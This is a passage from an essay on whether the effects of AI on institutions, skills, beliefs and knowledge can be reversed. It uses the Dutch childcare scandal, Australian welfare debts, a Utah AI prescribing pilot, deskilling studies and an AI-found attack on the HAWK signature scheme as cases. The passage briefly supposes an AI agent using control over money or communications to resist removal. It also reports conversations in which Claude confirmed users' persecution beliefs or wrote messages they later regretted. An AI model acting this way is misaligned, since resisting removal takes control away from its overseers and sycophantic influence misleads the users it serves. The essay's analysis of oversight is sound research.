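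Unlike Robodebt, this scheme used machine learning. Amnesty International explains in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that from 2013 a model trained on past cases gave applications a risk score, and officials checked those with high scores. Nationality was one of the model's inputs, and the officials did not learn why a case had scored high. But the model only selected people for checks and did not calculate what they owed. Other parents came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childminding agency. Without the model, the authority would probably have pursued different families, but the same rule would have ruined them.

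Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. Nearly 70,000 later applied for help, and the authorities have recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Each victim is entitled to at least 30,000 euros, and those who can show larger losses can get more. The government has also paid off many of their debts. The total cost is billions of euros. Case workers had to reconstruct what had happened to each family, and many parents waited years for a decision.

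Some families had lost their homes or separated by then. Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed in care between 2015 and 2020. When it later compared these families with similar ones, it found no clear sign that the scandal had made such placements more likely. But paying the parents cannot give a child back the years spent in poverty because of a false debt.

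### Making old decisions lawful afterwards

Australia chose a different remedy for an older and larger mistake. When the dates on a payslip did not match Centrelink's fortnights, staff often spread the earnings evenly across them, a method called income apportionment. Unlike Robodebt, it used real payslips, but it was also unlawful. *Miscalculation*, Klapdor's briefing for the Australian parliament, traces the practice to at least 1991 and reports that it may have affected 5.3 million debts held by 2.9 million people.

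The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) concluded that recalculating every affected debt was not feasible. The debts were 19 years old on average. Recalculating a simple debt would take 7.5 hours and a complex one 30, and the department could not solve the problem by hiring more staff because few people had the expertise needed. The department estimated that there were 5.5 million possible cases and that 63% of them were affected. Even if all the affected cases were simple, recalculating them would take about 26 million hours, or roughly 15,000 years of full-time work.

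Recalculation would also have increased some people's debts. In a sample of 409 debts, 66% would have fallen and 31% would have risen, with a median change of around A$100. In another 205 affected cases, the records were too incomplete to recalculate the debt.

Parliament instead passed a law that made the old method valid retrospectively. Services Australia's *Information about income apportionment* explains that people with affected debts can apply for a payment of up to A$600, and that the agency is restarting the repayments it had paused. A Parliament of Australia digest of the bill found that the government's explanatory material did not clearly justify the bill's retrospective effect.

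Here a legislature used its power to revise the law to avoid reversing most of the debts, by changing the rule that made them wrong. This may have been the most sensible option for a debt that was A$100 too high two decades ago, but a future government could do the same with millions of decisions made by an AI system. The larger and older the mistake, the stronger the argument that correcting it would cost too much. Whoever decides how long a system runs unchecked therefore also influences whether its victims ever get a proper correction.

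### Can a parliament bind itself?

Parliament could pass that law because it can reverse almost any of its earlier decisions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart examined the limits of this power in *The Concept of Law* (1961) by comparing two meanings of omnipotence. A legislature with "continuing" omnipotence has the same full powers at every moment, so no law it passes can limit what it may do later. A legislature with "self-embracing" omnipotence can permanently limit its own powers, but it is no longer omnipotent once it does. A legislature therefore cannot have both the power to bind its successors permanently and a guarantee that its predecessors have not bound it.

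Hart thought that logic could not settle whether a country's parliament can bind its successors. The answer depends on what the courts and officials accept as valid law, and in Britain they had generally accepted that it cannot. But even when a parliament is free to repeal a law, repeal may not restore the earlier state of affairs. In 1931 the British parliament promised not to make laws for Canada without Canada's consent. British lawyers could argue that a later parliament was free to repeal that promise, but no Canadian court would have accepted the repeal.

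The distinction creates a problem for both requirements. A country with continuing omnipotence can pass a law against ever giving an AI system power that people cannot take back, but the next parliament can repeal the law and grant that power. If the country can instead bind itself and entrenches the ban permanently, later citizens inherit a rule that they had no part in making and cannot change.

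An unamendable ban would be hard to reconcile with the Undo requirement because nobody could reverse it, and with the Future-choice requirement because it would take away one choice to protect others. Leaving the matter open does not avoid the difficulty, since each new government would then be free to settle it permanently.

### The paradox of locking in openness

The philosopher William MacAskill discusses a broader version of this problem in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He fears that one set of values could become permanent, possibly with the help of AI, before people have found out whether it is right. He proposes instead a society that keeps exploring different moral views for a long time. But such a society may have to lock in some institutions and ideas, such as protections for free debate, to stop people from ending the exploration. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox.

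A small calculation shows why someone might accept the bargain. Suppose a country has ten options each year, one of which is an irrevocable grant that leaves it with a single option. If each year's government has a 5% chance of choosing that grant, the chance that the country still has all ten options after 50 years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. A permanent ban on the grant would remove one option and keep the other nine. The case for the ban depends on whether people have correctly identified the dangerous option, because banning what was actually the best of the ten would be a permanent mistake.

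One reply to the paradox is that a generation may entrench procedures but not outcomes. It could protect regular elections, free speech and the right to revoke any grant of power, while leaving tax rates and hospital policy to later voters. Michael Rose's argument in the Intergenerational Justice Review for stable democratic institutions supports a similar conclusion, as does Thompson's idea of trusteeship.

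The reply works well for the clearest cases, but procedures and outcomes are often hard to separate. Iñigo González-Ricoy's article in the same journal describes how, in 1997, Chile's Supreme Court struck down the government's approval of a logging project covering 270,000 hectares of untouched forest. The court held that the constitutional right to an unpolluted environment also protected future generations. That right guarantees an outcome, yet enforcing it left later Chileans a choice that felling the forest would have taken away. A rule that hospitals must keep some doctors who can read scans unaided would work similarly.

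Procedures can also stop serving their original purpose. The journal's editors compare the right to own a firearm in 1790 with the right to own an automatic weapon today. Similarly, a constitution might require a human to approve every decision to stop someone's benefits. If AI later prepared a thousand such decisions a day for each official, the official could obey the rule without really deciding anything, and no one could replace the rule with a better one if the constitution made it unamendable.

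A weaker form of entrenchment avoids the worst of this. A country could require two votes several years apart, or a two-thirds majority, both to grant power irrevocably and to change the rule itself. Later citizens could then change the rule if it proved foolish, but a determined majority could still give up power permanently, so the protection would be incomplete. This limitation seems acceptable because people who write such a rule today know very little about the AI systems it will eventually govern.

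### Powers that could become irrevocable

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and behaviour it wants its Claude AI models to have. Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows. It considers granting them high-stakes power that could become irrevocable a substantially further step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid taking that step for now wherever possible. It also warns that people might take it by accident.

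A government could lose the ability to take back authority by accident, without passing a law that gives it up. A city might let an AI system run its water supply under a contract it can cancel at a month's notice. Ten years later, it could still legally cancel the contract but might have no engineers who could take over. AI also adds a danger that earlier tools such as Robodebt's software did not pose, because a capable agent with control over money or communications might use them to resist being removed.

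Anthropic's constitution governs only Anthropic's models, and the company expects to revise it. In Hart's terms, Anthropic has kept a continuing power over its own rules, so it could later drop its caution about granting AI irrevocable authority. Governments and other companies that hand authority to AI would need their own restrictions.

Utah is testing a more limited grant. In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), Becker's Hospital Review describes a state-approved pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Oversight loosens in stages:

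| Patients | What a physician does | What can still be undone |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription beforehand | A wrong prescription never reaches the patient |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | The physician can stop a treatment that has begun |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Errors outside the sample may go unnoticed |

The state can revoke the system's authority by stopping the pilot or restoring an earlier stage. Restoring the first stage would be easy while there are few patients. But if the system were issuing 10,000 prescriptions a week and a physician needed three minutes to approve each one, approvals would take 500 hours a week, which is full-time work for more than 12 physicians. Unless someone had kept enough physicians available, the state would have to accept either less oversight than it wanted or far fewer prescriptions.

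The early stages may also miss rare faults. A fault that affects one patient in 1,000 has only about a 39% chance of appearing among the first 500. If a physician then checked 20 prescriptions a week, the chance of catching that fault would be about 2% each week. This risk is probably acceptable for acne creams, because most side effects end when the patient stops the treatment. The same stages would be much less suitable for drugs that can do permanent damage. A safer design would tighten oversight automatically when errors passed a set level, without anyone having to win a political argument first.

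### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law or permission on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This shifts the task of organising a majority from the people who want to take authority back to those who want to keep the arrangement, which counters the advantage that Pierson saw in existing policies.

Legislators often renew laws that are due to expire. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States passed the Patriot Act, which included 16 surveillance powers due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in March 2020. Utah's 2024 AI law was due to expire in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027. An expiry date therefore doesn't guarantee a real choice, though these cases don't show that such dates are useless, since legislators may renew a law after careful thought.

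González-Ricoy considers sunset clauses unsuitable for constitutions, because people need their basic law to be stable and predictable. Regular constitutional conventions could work better if they were inclusive, properly deliberative and authorised by the public. This objection to sunset clauses is weaker for a permission to use one kind of software, since few basic rights depend on it. A supplier that wants the certainty of a longer term can charge more to cover the risk of losing the contract.

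Expiry ends only the legal authority to use a system. If the regional health service's permission to use its system lapsed when it had no radiologists, the region would have to renew it or leave patients without scans. The vote on renewal would be more meaningful if the service first had to read all its scans without the system for a week. The board would then know the consequences of refusing renewal, and the service would have a reason to keep enough radiologists for the exercise. Debts that officials raised before the expiry date would also stay in force, unless the legislators provided otherwise.

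### Revocable authority and the duty to repair

Both requirements call for authority that people can take back in practice. Under the Future-choice requirement, an agency loses some control over future decisions if its staff cannot override a program, even if a minister could abolish the program tomorrow. Under the Undo requirement, the agency must also be able to reverse decisions the program has already made.

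Chin and colleagues judge control by whether people can set goals and reliably achieve them. By that standard, the Australian government was largely in control of Robodebt, because it could have stopped the scheme in 2016 and chose not to. The people with false debts had much less control over their own lives. Under the Future-choice requirement, this can count as a loss of control that ends once they can make their own decisions again. Its supporters may think that justice requires refunds, but refunds would restore control only for people whom the debts had left unable to pursue their goals, for example because they had lost their home.

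Under the Undo requirement, control includes repairing wrongs. A government that stopped Robodebt but kept the A$751 million would not meet the requirement, even if the country could freely choose its next welfare policy. Repaying the money was not enough either, because the deaths and the lost years remained. On this view, an agency should not automate a kind of decision until it can find and reverse the wrong ones.

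That ability depends mostly on records. For every automated decision, an agency could store the data it used, the version of the program, and the names of any officials who reviewed it. If the agency later found a fault, it could list everyone affected and recalculate their cases with a corrected program. The Australian department could not do this for debts that were 19 years old on average and had missing payslips. Supporters of the Future-choice requirement also have a reason to want these records, because an agency that cannot tell which decisions its program got wrong has little basis for deciding whether to keep using it.

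## Epistemic reversal: recovering skills, judgement and values

An agency that keeps complete records of its automated decisions still needs people who can tell which were wrong. Several years of working with AI may have changed those people. In the regional health service, radiologists who rarely read scans may have become worse at it, and trainees who have always had the software may never have learned to work without it. Doctors and patients may have picked up new beliefs from AI, or come to want a different kind of medicine. AI may also have contributed to discoveries that people cannot unlearn.

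Practice might restore a radiologist's skill, but a trainee who never had it needs full training. It is much less clear how anyone could restore people's old beliefs and wishes, or whether anyone should.

### Skills that fade

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decline, through long disuse, of a skill that somebody once had. Each decision to leave a task to AI may be sensible, but over the years these decisions remove the practice that maintained the skill. The remedy is simple in principle, because people can resume practising. The decline is also fairly easy to notice if there are earlier test results for comparison.

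The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The 6% figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from this study and refers to a fall of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate.

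Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors may still have had the skill but paid less attention. The study cannot show how long the effect would last, because the centres kept using AI on other days.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled as the centres took more people from their waiting lists. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would fall both with and without the AI. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. The fall in detection without AI remained after a statistical adjustment for age and sex, but that cannot rule out other differences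 between the patients. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the published criticisms of the study, including that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel and that the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall.

A Norwegian trial tested what happens once the AI has gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

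| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary and would disappear once the AI was gone. That is plausible, but the trial did not measure unaided work while the doctors were using AI, so it could not show a decline followed by a recovery. The experienced doctors' results are also statistically compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

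These doctors also used AI for only months and went on examining every patient themselves, whereas the health service's radiologists have read few scans for five years. Aviation has a longer record. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, research on pilots shows that automation leaves their manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. If radiologists are similar, they might still recognise an obvious tumour but have more trouble with unusual scans, where the service would most need them to correct the software.

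*The enrichment paradox* (2026) tries to describe such losses with one mathematical model. It estimates a monthly forgetting rate of 0.01 for the spatial memory of people who use satellite navigation and 0.002 for airline pilots' awareness of their situation. After five years without practice, a radiologist would lose about 45% of the skill at the first rate but about 11% at the second, so the model gives little guidance about a profession whose rate has not been estimated. The paper also sets each field's rate separately to match the decline that earlier researchers had observed there, so a good match is weak evidence for the model. The match also does not show whether practice would reverse the decline.

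### Signs of recovery

An experiment on spotting false news provides some direct evidence of recovery. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) held three sessions over four weeks with 67 people. In each session, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it.

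On new items that participants judged after using the chatbot, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. But at the start of the last session, before they used the chatbot again, their accuracy was only 6.8 points lower than at the start of the study, a difference that could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues conclude that people partly recovered between sessions, and that short-term dependence or tiredness explained some of the drop. The experiment cannot separate the effects of dependence and tiredness because it had no comparison group that did the same work without a chatbot. It also did not show that people had learned anything lasting from the chatbot.

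Going two weeks without a chatbot is a much easier test than returning to a profession after five years away. However, psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments in the 1880s that people usually relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. The health service could apply this by giving returning radiologists old scans with known outcomes. At 40 scans a day, a radiologist would read 1,000 in five weeks and find out after each one whether they were right. Even if this took five months, it would be much quicker than training somebody new for five years.

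### Skills that nobody learned

Most experiments in which researchers took AI away involved people who were still learning and so had little skill to lose. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A second chatbot, with instructions designed to protect learning, improved practice results by 127% and largely avoided the harm in the exam.

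The students seem to have used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. *The enrichment paradox* reports that the exam results came after four 90-minute sessions. The results show that the students learned less in those sessions, but not whether they caught up later in the year.

Programmers had a similar problem in an experiment at Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 of them to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The assistant did not make people significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to it.

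Quiz scores depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the whole task scored 39%, while those who had it write the code and then made sure they understood it scored 86%. Each group was tiny, because only 26 people used the assistant and they did so in six different ways. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it tested what people had just learned, not how much they would remember.

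Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after only 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant. Participants worked on 12 fraction problems, some with the help of an assistant that had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

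That experiment had a serious flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI who were bad at fractions could reach three by copying the assistant's answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which biased the comparison in favour of the group without AI. In a larger replication, the researchers tested everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the group without AI, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found 76% against 89%.

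People who had used AI are unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. The people without AI had practised on the earlier problems, and those with it may have become less willing to make an effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel harder by comparison. They tested people immediately, so the effect might fade by the next morning or build up with daily use. In the replication, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. However, people chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

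AI can also help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later did better than those trained conventionally, although the study included only six doctors. This may be because software that marks a growth shows beginners where to look but leaves the rest of the work to them, whereas a chatbot that supplies the answer leaves them nothing to practise.

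Changing how people use AI is easier than removing the technology. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people handed less work to an AI assistant after receiving feedback on what their use of it meant for their own practice. A health service could build similar feedback into its software, or have trainees record their reading of a scan before they see the AI's.

If it does neither, the gap will be hard to detect, because a trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier score to compare against, as an experienced radiologist would. The trainee might pass every examination that allows the software and seem fully qualified until the software fails. Recovery would then require a complete training programme and experienced radiologists to teach it, and the service may have neither if it has also stopped hiring juniors.

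### When people and models learn from each other

Skills are at least easy to test, for example by checking whether someone can tell if a scan shows a tumour. Beliefs can be harder to check, particularly if the source people consult has learned from those same people. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback could trap a whole population in a false belief. AI models learn from what people write and approve of, people adopt some of what the models tell them, and the next models learn from those people.

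In their mathematical model, one AI system and *N* − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown quantity, such as the share of tumours that a scan-reading system misses. The people keep making their own imperfect measurements. In every round, the AI system combines everyone's current estimates and reports the result, and each person combines that report with their own measurements. They treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI system then learns from their overconfident estimates.

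The population ends up certain of a false answer if

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1

where *λ*₁ is the weight the AI system gives to each person's estimate and *λ*₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI system's. The left side is roughly the factor by which old confidence grows on each trip from the people to the AI system and back. If it is below 1, old opinions fade and new measurements eventually prevail. If it is above 1, old opinions grow faster than evidence arrives. With 100 people, two weights of just over 0.1 are enough, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust others less as a group grows.

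The paper defines lock-in as irreversible, but in its model lock-in is irreversible only while trust stays high. Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.2. Each round trip then multiplies old confidence by 4, and ten round trips multiply it by about a million. If people cut the weight they give the AI system to 0.04, the factor falls to 0.8 and old confidence starts to shrink. Undoing the growth from the first ten round trips would then take about 62 more. So people could escape, but slowly, and only if they began to doubt the AI system when they felt surest that it was right. Fact-checking and AI knowledge that does not come from human opinion would also help.

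The evidence that this is happening is preliminary. In a simulation, a language model played 100 people who discussed four contested topics with an authority that secretly summarised their own views. After many rounds, they converged on an extreme position on every topic. The simulated people were all copies of one model told to trust the authority, so real people might well have disagreed for longer.

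Qiu and colleagues also measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, using a year of real conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT. Variety declined over time among users of GPT-4 but increased among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model. The trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could study, as the hypothesis predicts. They do not know why, and the decline in variety does not show that users came to hold false beliefs, let alone permanently.

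Individual false beliefs can be corrected, though imperfectly. Rani and colleagues summarise decades of research in which people kept reasoning from false information after it was explicitly retracted. They also cite an experiment in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22%, so AI can help correct false beliefs as well as cause them.

### Influence in real conversations

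In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. An automated system rated each conversation for its potential to cause these problems. It could not see what most users did afterwards, so its ratings describe risk rather than actual harm.

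The most common serious problem was severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some cases Claude confirmed users' belief that others were persecuting them, or wrote complete romantic messages that they apparently sent unchanged. A few users later regretted this, including one who said "it wasn't me" about such a message.

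Sharma and colleagues found that a higher share of user ratings were positive for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than for conversations in general. Developers use such ratings to train models, so training could reward influence that people would regret if they understood it. The researchers also found that these conversations seemed to become more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not establish the cause, which may have been a change in which users gave ratings.

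In this framework, losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, judge it or act on their values. Someone who has satellite navigation does not lose power by forgetting how to navigate by the stars, but a region does lose power if nobody there can check its scan-reading software. The same distinction can determine which lost skills to restore under the Future-choice requirement, while the Undo requirement covers them all.

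### If AI has changed what people want

Suppose the region surveys its patients after five years and finds that most are happy with the software and think it would be a waste of money to have a doctor look at every scan. They may be right, since the software may be excellent. But they may also have lowered their standards because they have forgotten what talking to a radiologist was like, or because the chatbot that explains their results keeps telling them that human readers are slow and unreliable.

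AI's influence on people's goals is the hardest problem for the Future-choice requirement. Chin and colleagues define control to include choosing goals, so if AI has shaped people's goals, they could achieve all of them and still not be in control. A society might change in whatever direction its AI systems led it and approve of each change once it had happened.

Such approval is weaker evidence when the software has shaped patients' standards in its favour. Suppose the board thinks the software is equally likely to serve patients well or badly, and that patients would have a 90% chance of approving of good software. If patients with independent standards would have only a 20% chance of approving of bad software, their approval raises the probability that the software is good from 50% to about 82%. If the software has shaped their standards so that they would have an 80% chance of approving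 of bad software, their approval raises that probability to only about 53%.

The usual reply is that all values have outside causes, including parents, schools, religions, friends and advertisements. If a farmer came to care about the suffering of animals after talking to a chatbot, it would be strange to dismiss that concern because of where it came from.

The reply refutes the idea that AI influence is illegitimate simply because it is influence. Some influence may still be unacceptable, and people already distinguish a good teacher's influence from a cult's. Philosophers have proposed several ways to make this distinction.

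In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt asks whether people want to have the desires that move them. An addict who craves a drug but wishes the craving would stop is not acting freely in this sense. This test would identify users who keep asking a chatbot what to say to their partner and wish they could stop. But it would miss anyone whose wishes about their own desires had also changed.

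John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) argues, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to it, provided that nothing was impairing their ability to reflect. This test works better for hidden influence, and a health service could partly apply it by telling patients that the chatbot's developer had trained it on approval ratings, or that the software's supplier had paid for the chatbot, and asking whether they still held the same opinion. The proviso remains difficult, because AI might have weakened the ability to reflect that the test relies on.

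Sharma and colleagues found regret in some conversations. Regret is evidence that an influence was unwelcome, but a lack of regret is weaker evidence that it was welcome, because people whose values have changed completely have no reason to regret the influence.

Comparing people who have had different amounts of exposure avoids some of these difficulties. If the health service kept human readers in two of its dozen hospitals, it could find out whether patients there wanted the same things as patients elsewhere. It could also let some patients switch for a few months and ask them again. A difference between the groups would show that the technology had probably affected patients' values, which a survey of its users alone could not show. It would not show whose values were better. Such a comparison becomes impossible once everyone uses the same system.

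None of these tests is decisive, but each requires something people can protect, such as honest information about how an AI system was trained, or communities that use less AI. Supporters of the Future-choice requirement therefore have to care about how people's wishes form, not only whether they are fulfilled.

Values pose a different problem for the Undo requirement. Restoring the old ones would mean changing people again, probably against their present wishes, and the old values had outside causes too. It would be more reasonable to restore the conditions in which people can reconsider, for example by giving them information and alternatives they had lacked. Some would then return to their earlier views and others would not. This would no longer be a return to a baseline, and it is very close to the Future-choice requirement.

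### A discovery that nobody can take back

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack on a digital signature scheme called HAWK. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. HAWK, designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000.

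The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would therefore make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

Deleting the paper on the HAWK attack would not make its readers forget it, and anyone with a similar model could probably find the attack again. But HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, as PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). The decision affected by the attack was still easy to reverse because nobody had deployed HAWK.

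Replacing the scheme would have been much harder if millions of devices had already relied on it to check their software updates. Their makers would have had to replace it on every device before criminals learned to forge a signature, but they could have re-signed genuine updates with a different scheme. A similar attack on an encryption method could cause damage that replacing the method would not repair, because anyone who had stored old encrypted messages could then read them.

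A strict version of the Undo requirement would count the discovery as a loss of control, just as it would count publishing a cure. This seems wrong, because HAWK was already weak before anybody knew it. Somebody else might have found the weakness and kept it secret, whereas this discovery gave the designers a chance to respond. A defender of the requirement could instead apply Verbruggen's functional standard and ask whether people can still sign messages securely. They can as long as another scheme works, so by that standard the consequences were reversible, even though nobody can undo the discovery itself.

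The Future-choice requirement leads to the same verdict more directly. It also explains why some discoveries would be worse. A method for making a dangerous virus would be just as permanent as the attack on HAWK, but people could not replace the human body the way they can replace HAWK with another design.

### Knowledge that can die out

Some knowledge is less durable than a published attack. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenge the common belief that nobody can uninvent the atomic bomb. Designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work alongside others and cannot fully write down. Designers at the American weapons laboratories told them that much of the work depended on judgement that newcomers took years to develop.

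The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet it needed four years after the war to test its own. Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American project, took until 1952. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, have been uninvented. Later designers would know that a bomb was possible and understand the physics, but they would have to reinvent much of the rest.

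The United States has since lost some of this knowledge by accident. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the government no longer knew how to make a material used in one of its warheads. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who had made the material had retired or left. The government learned to make it again, after about a year's delay and at a cost of nearly $70 million.

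The attack on HAWK is at the other extreme, because someone else can use it from a written description alone. Reading scans is closer to designing weapons. A textbook can describe a tumour, but radiologists learn to notice a faint one by reading thousands of scans beside someone who already can. A region could therefore lose that ability within a generation without anyone deciding to give it up, by the same process that might one day leave the world with nobody who can design a bomb.

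AI could change which knowledge survives. A model trained on radiologists' readings may preserve some of their judgement after they retire, although people would still have to find a way to learn it from the model. Dangerous knowledge could also outlast the last person who practised it if a model acquired enough of weapons designers' judgement. It would then no longer be enough to stop training new designers to make that knowledge disappear.

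## Why undoing one kind of change depends on the others

When a region's doctors can no longer read scans unaided, the region also loses its best way to find out when its software is wrong. If nobody knows the software is wrong, nobody has a reason to pay for a replacement or change the rules that protect it. Going back usually requires epistemic, institutional, economic and physical reversal together, and a failure in any one of them can stop the attempt.

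### One attempt from start to finish

Suppose the regional health service's software misses one kind of tumour. Somebody first has to notice the problem. Patients return with advanced cancer a year or two after a clear scan, but each of the dozen hospitals sees only a few of them. To find out whether the software was at fault, a radiologist has to check the old scan for a faint tumour. If no radiologist can recognise one any more, the cases look like bad luck.

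A radiologist who finds ten tumours that the software missed still has no authority to suspend it. The board does, but the supplier will reply that every reader misses some tumours, and the board will probably want a larger review before it votes. That review needs more people who can read scans, and the shortage of such people, which already delayed the discovery, will delay the vote as well.

The service then has to pay for an alternative, and it can afford the rival system but not a rebuilt radiology department. The rival system is worth buying only if it catches the tumours that the present one misses, and somebody has to test that too.

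Even with the money, the hospitals have to carry out the change. They can remove the software quickly, but they also need to install the rival system or recruit radiologists, book fewer scans until the new arrangement works, and trace the patients whose scans the software misread.

The attempt succeeds only if all four steps do. If each step has a 90% chance of success, independently of the others, the attempt has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴), so even a service that is well prepared at every step would fail about one time in three.

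The whole attempt can't be more likely to succeed than its weakest step. Suppose the service has a 99% chance of success at each of three steps and a 10% chance at the fourth, finding the money. The whole attempt then succeeds 9.7% of the time. Making the three strong steps certain would raise that only to 10%, while doubling the chance of finding the money would raise it to about 19%.

### Why the steps tend to fail together

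In practice the steps share causes, above all the number of radiologists the service has kept. Suppose five out of six regions kept a small team and succeed at each step 98% of the time, while the sixth dismissed all its radiologists and succeeds at each step half the time. The average for each step is still 90%, but 78% of attempts now succeed at every step. If one service in ten failed at every step and the rest never failed, 90% of attempts would succeed.

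So if the average chances stay the same, shared causes raise the figure above 66%. But an attempt in the sixth region has only about a 6% chance of success, compared with 92% in the others. A second attempt there would raise the chance to just 12%, whereas if failures were independent, it would raise the chance from 66% to 88%.

Some steps also work against each other. The longer a fault continues, the more likely somebody is to notice it, but the less likely the service is to still have the staff and money to go back. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and it lowers the chance that every step succeeds. If each of four steps succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that all four succeed could be as low as 60%, which would require that no two steps ever fail in the same attempt.

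Relying on AI can also lower each step's chance of success, which has a larger effect. If the loss of radiologists reduced that chance from 90% to 70%, the chance that all four steps succeed would fall from 66% to 24%, assuming the steps are independent. For a service that has relied on its software for years, this probably matters much more than how failures overlap.

### How losses spread through a society

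Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar dependence in whole countries, where people who lose influence in one domain are less able to reverse a loss in another. They begin with wages. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, so people influence what firms produce largely with money they earned by working. If AI did the work, households would have less to spend, and firms that used AI would have more, including for lobbying and advertising. Expecting this could be enough to start the process, because employers and students have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace.

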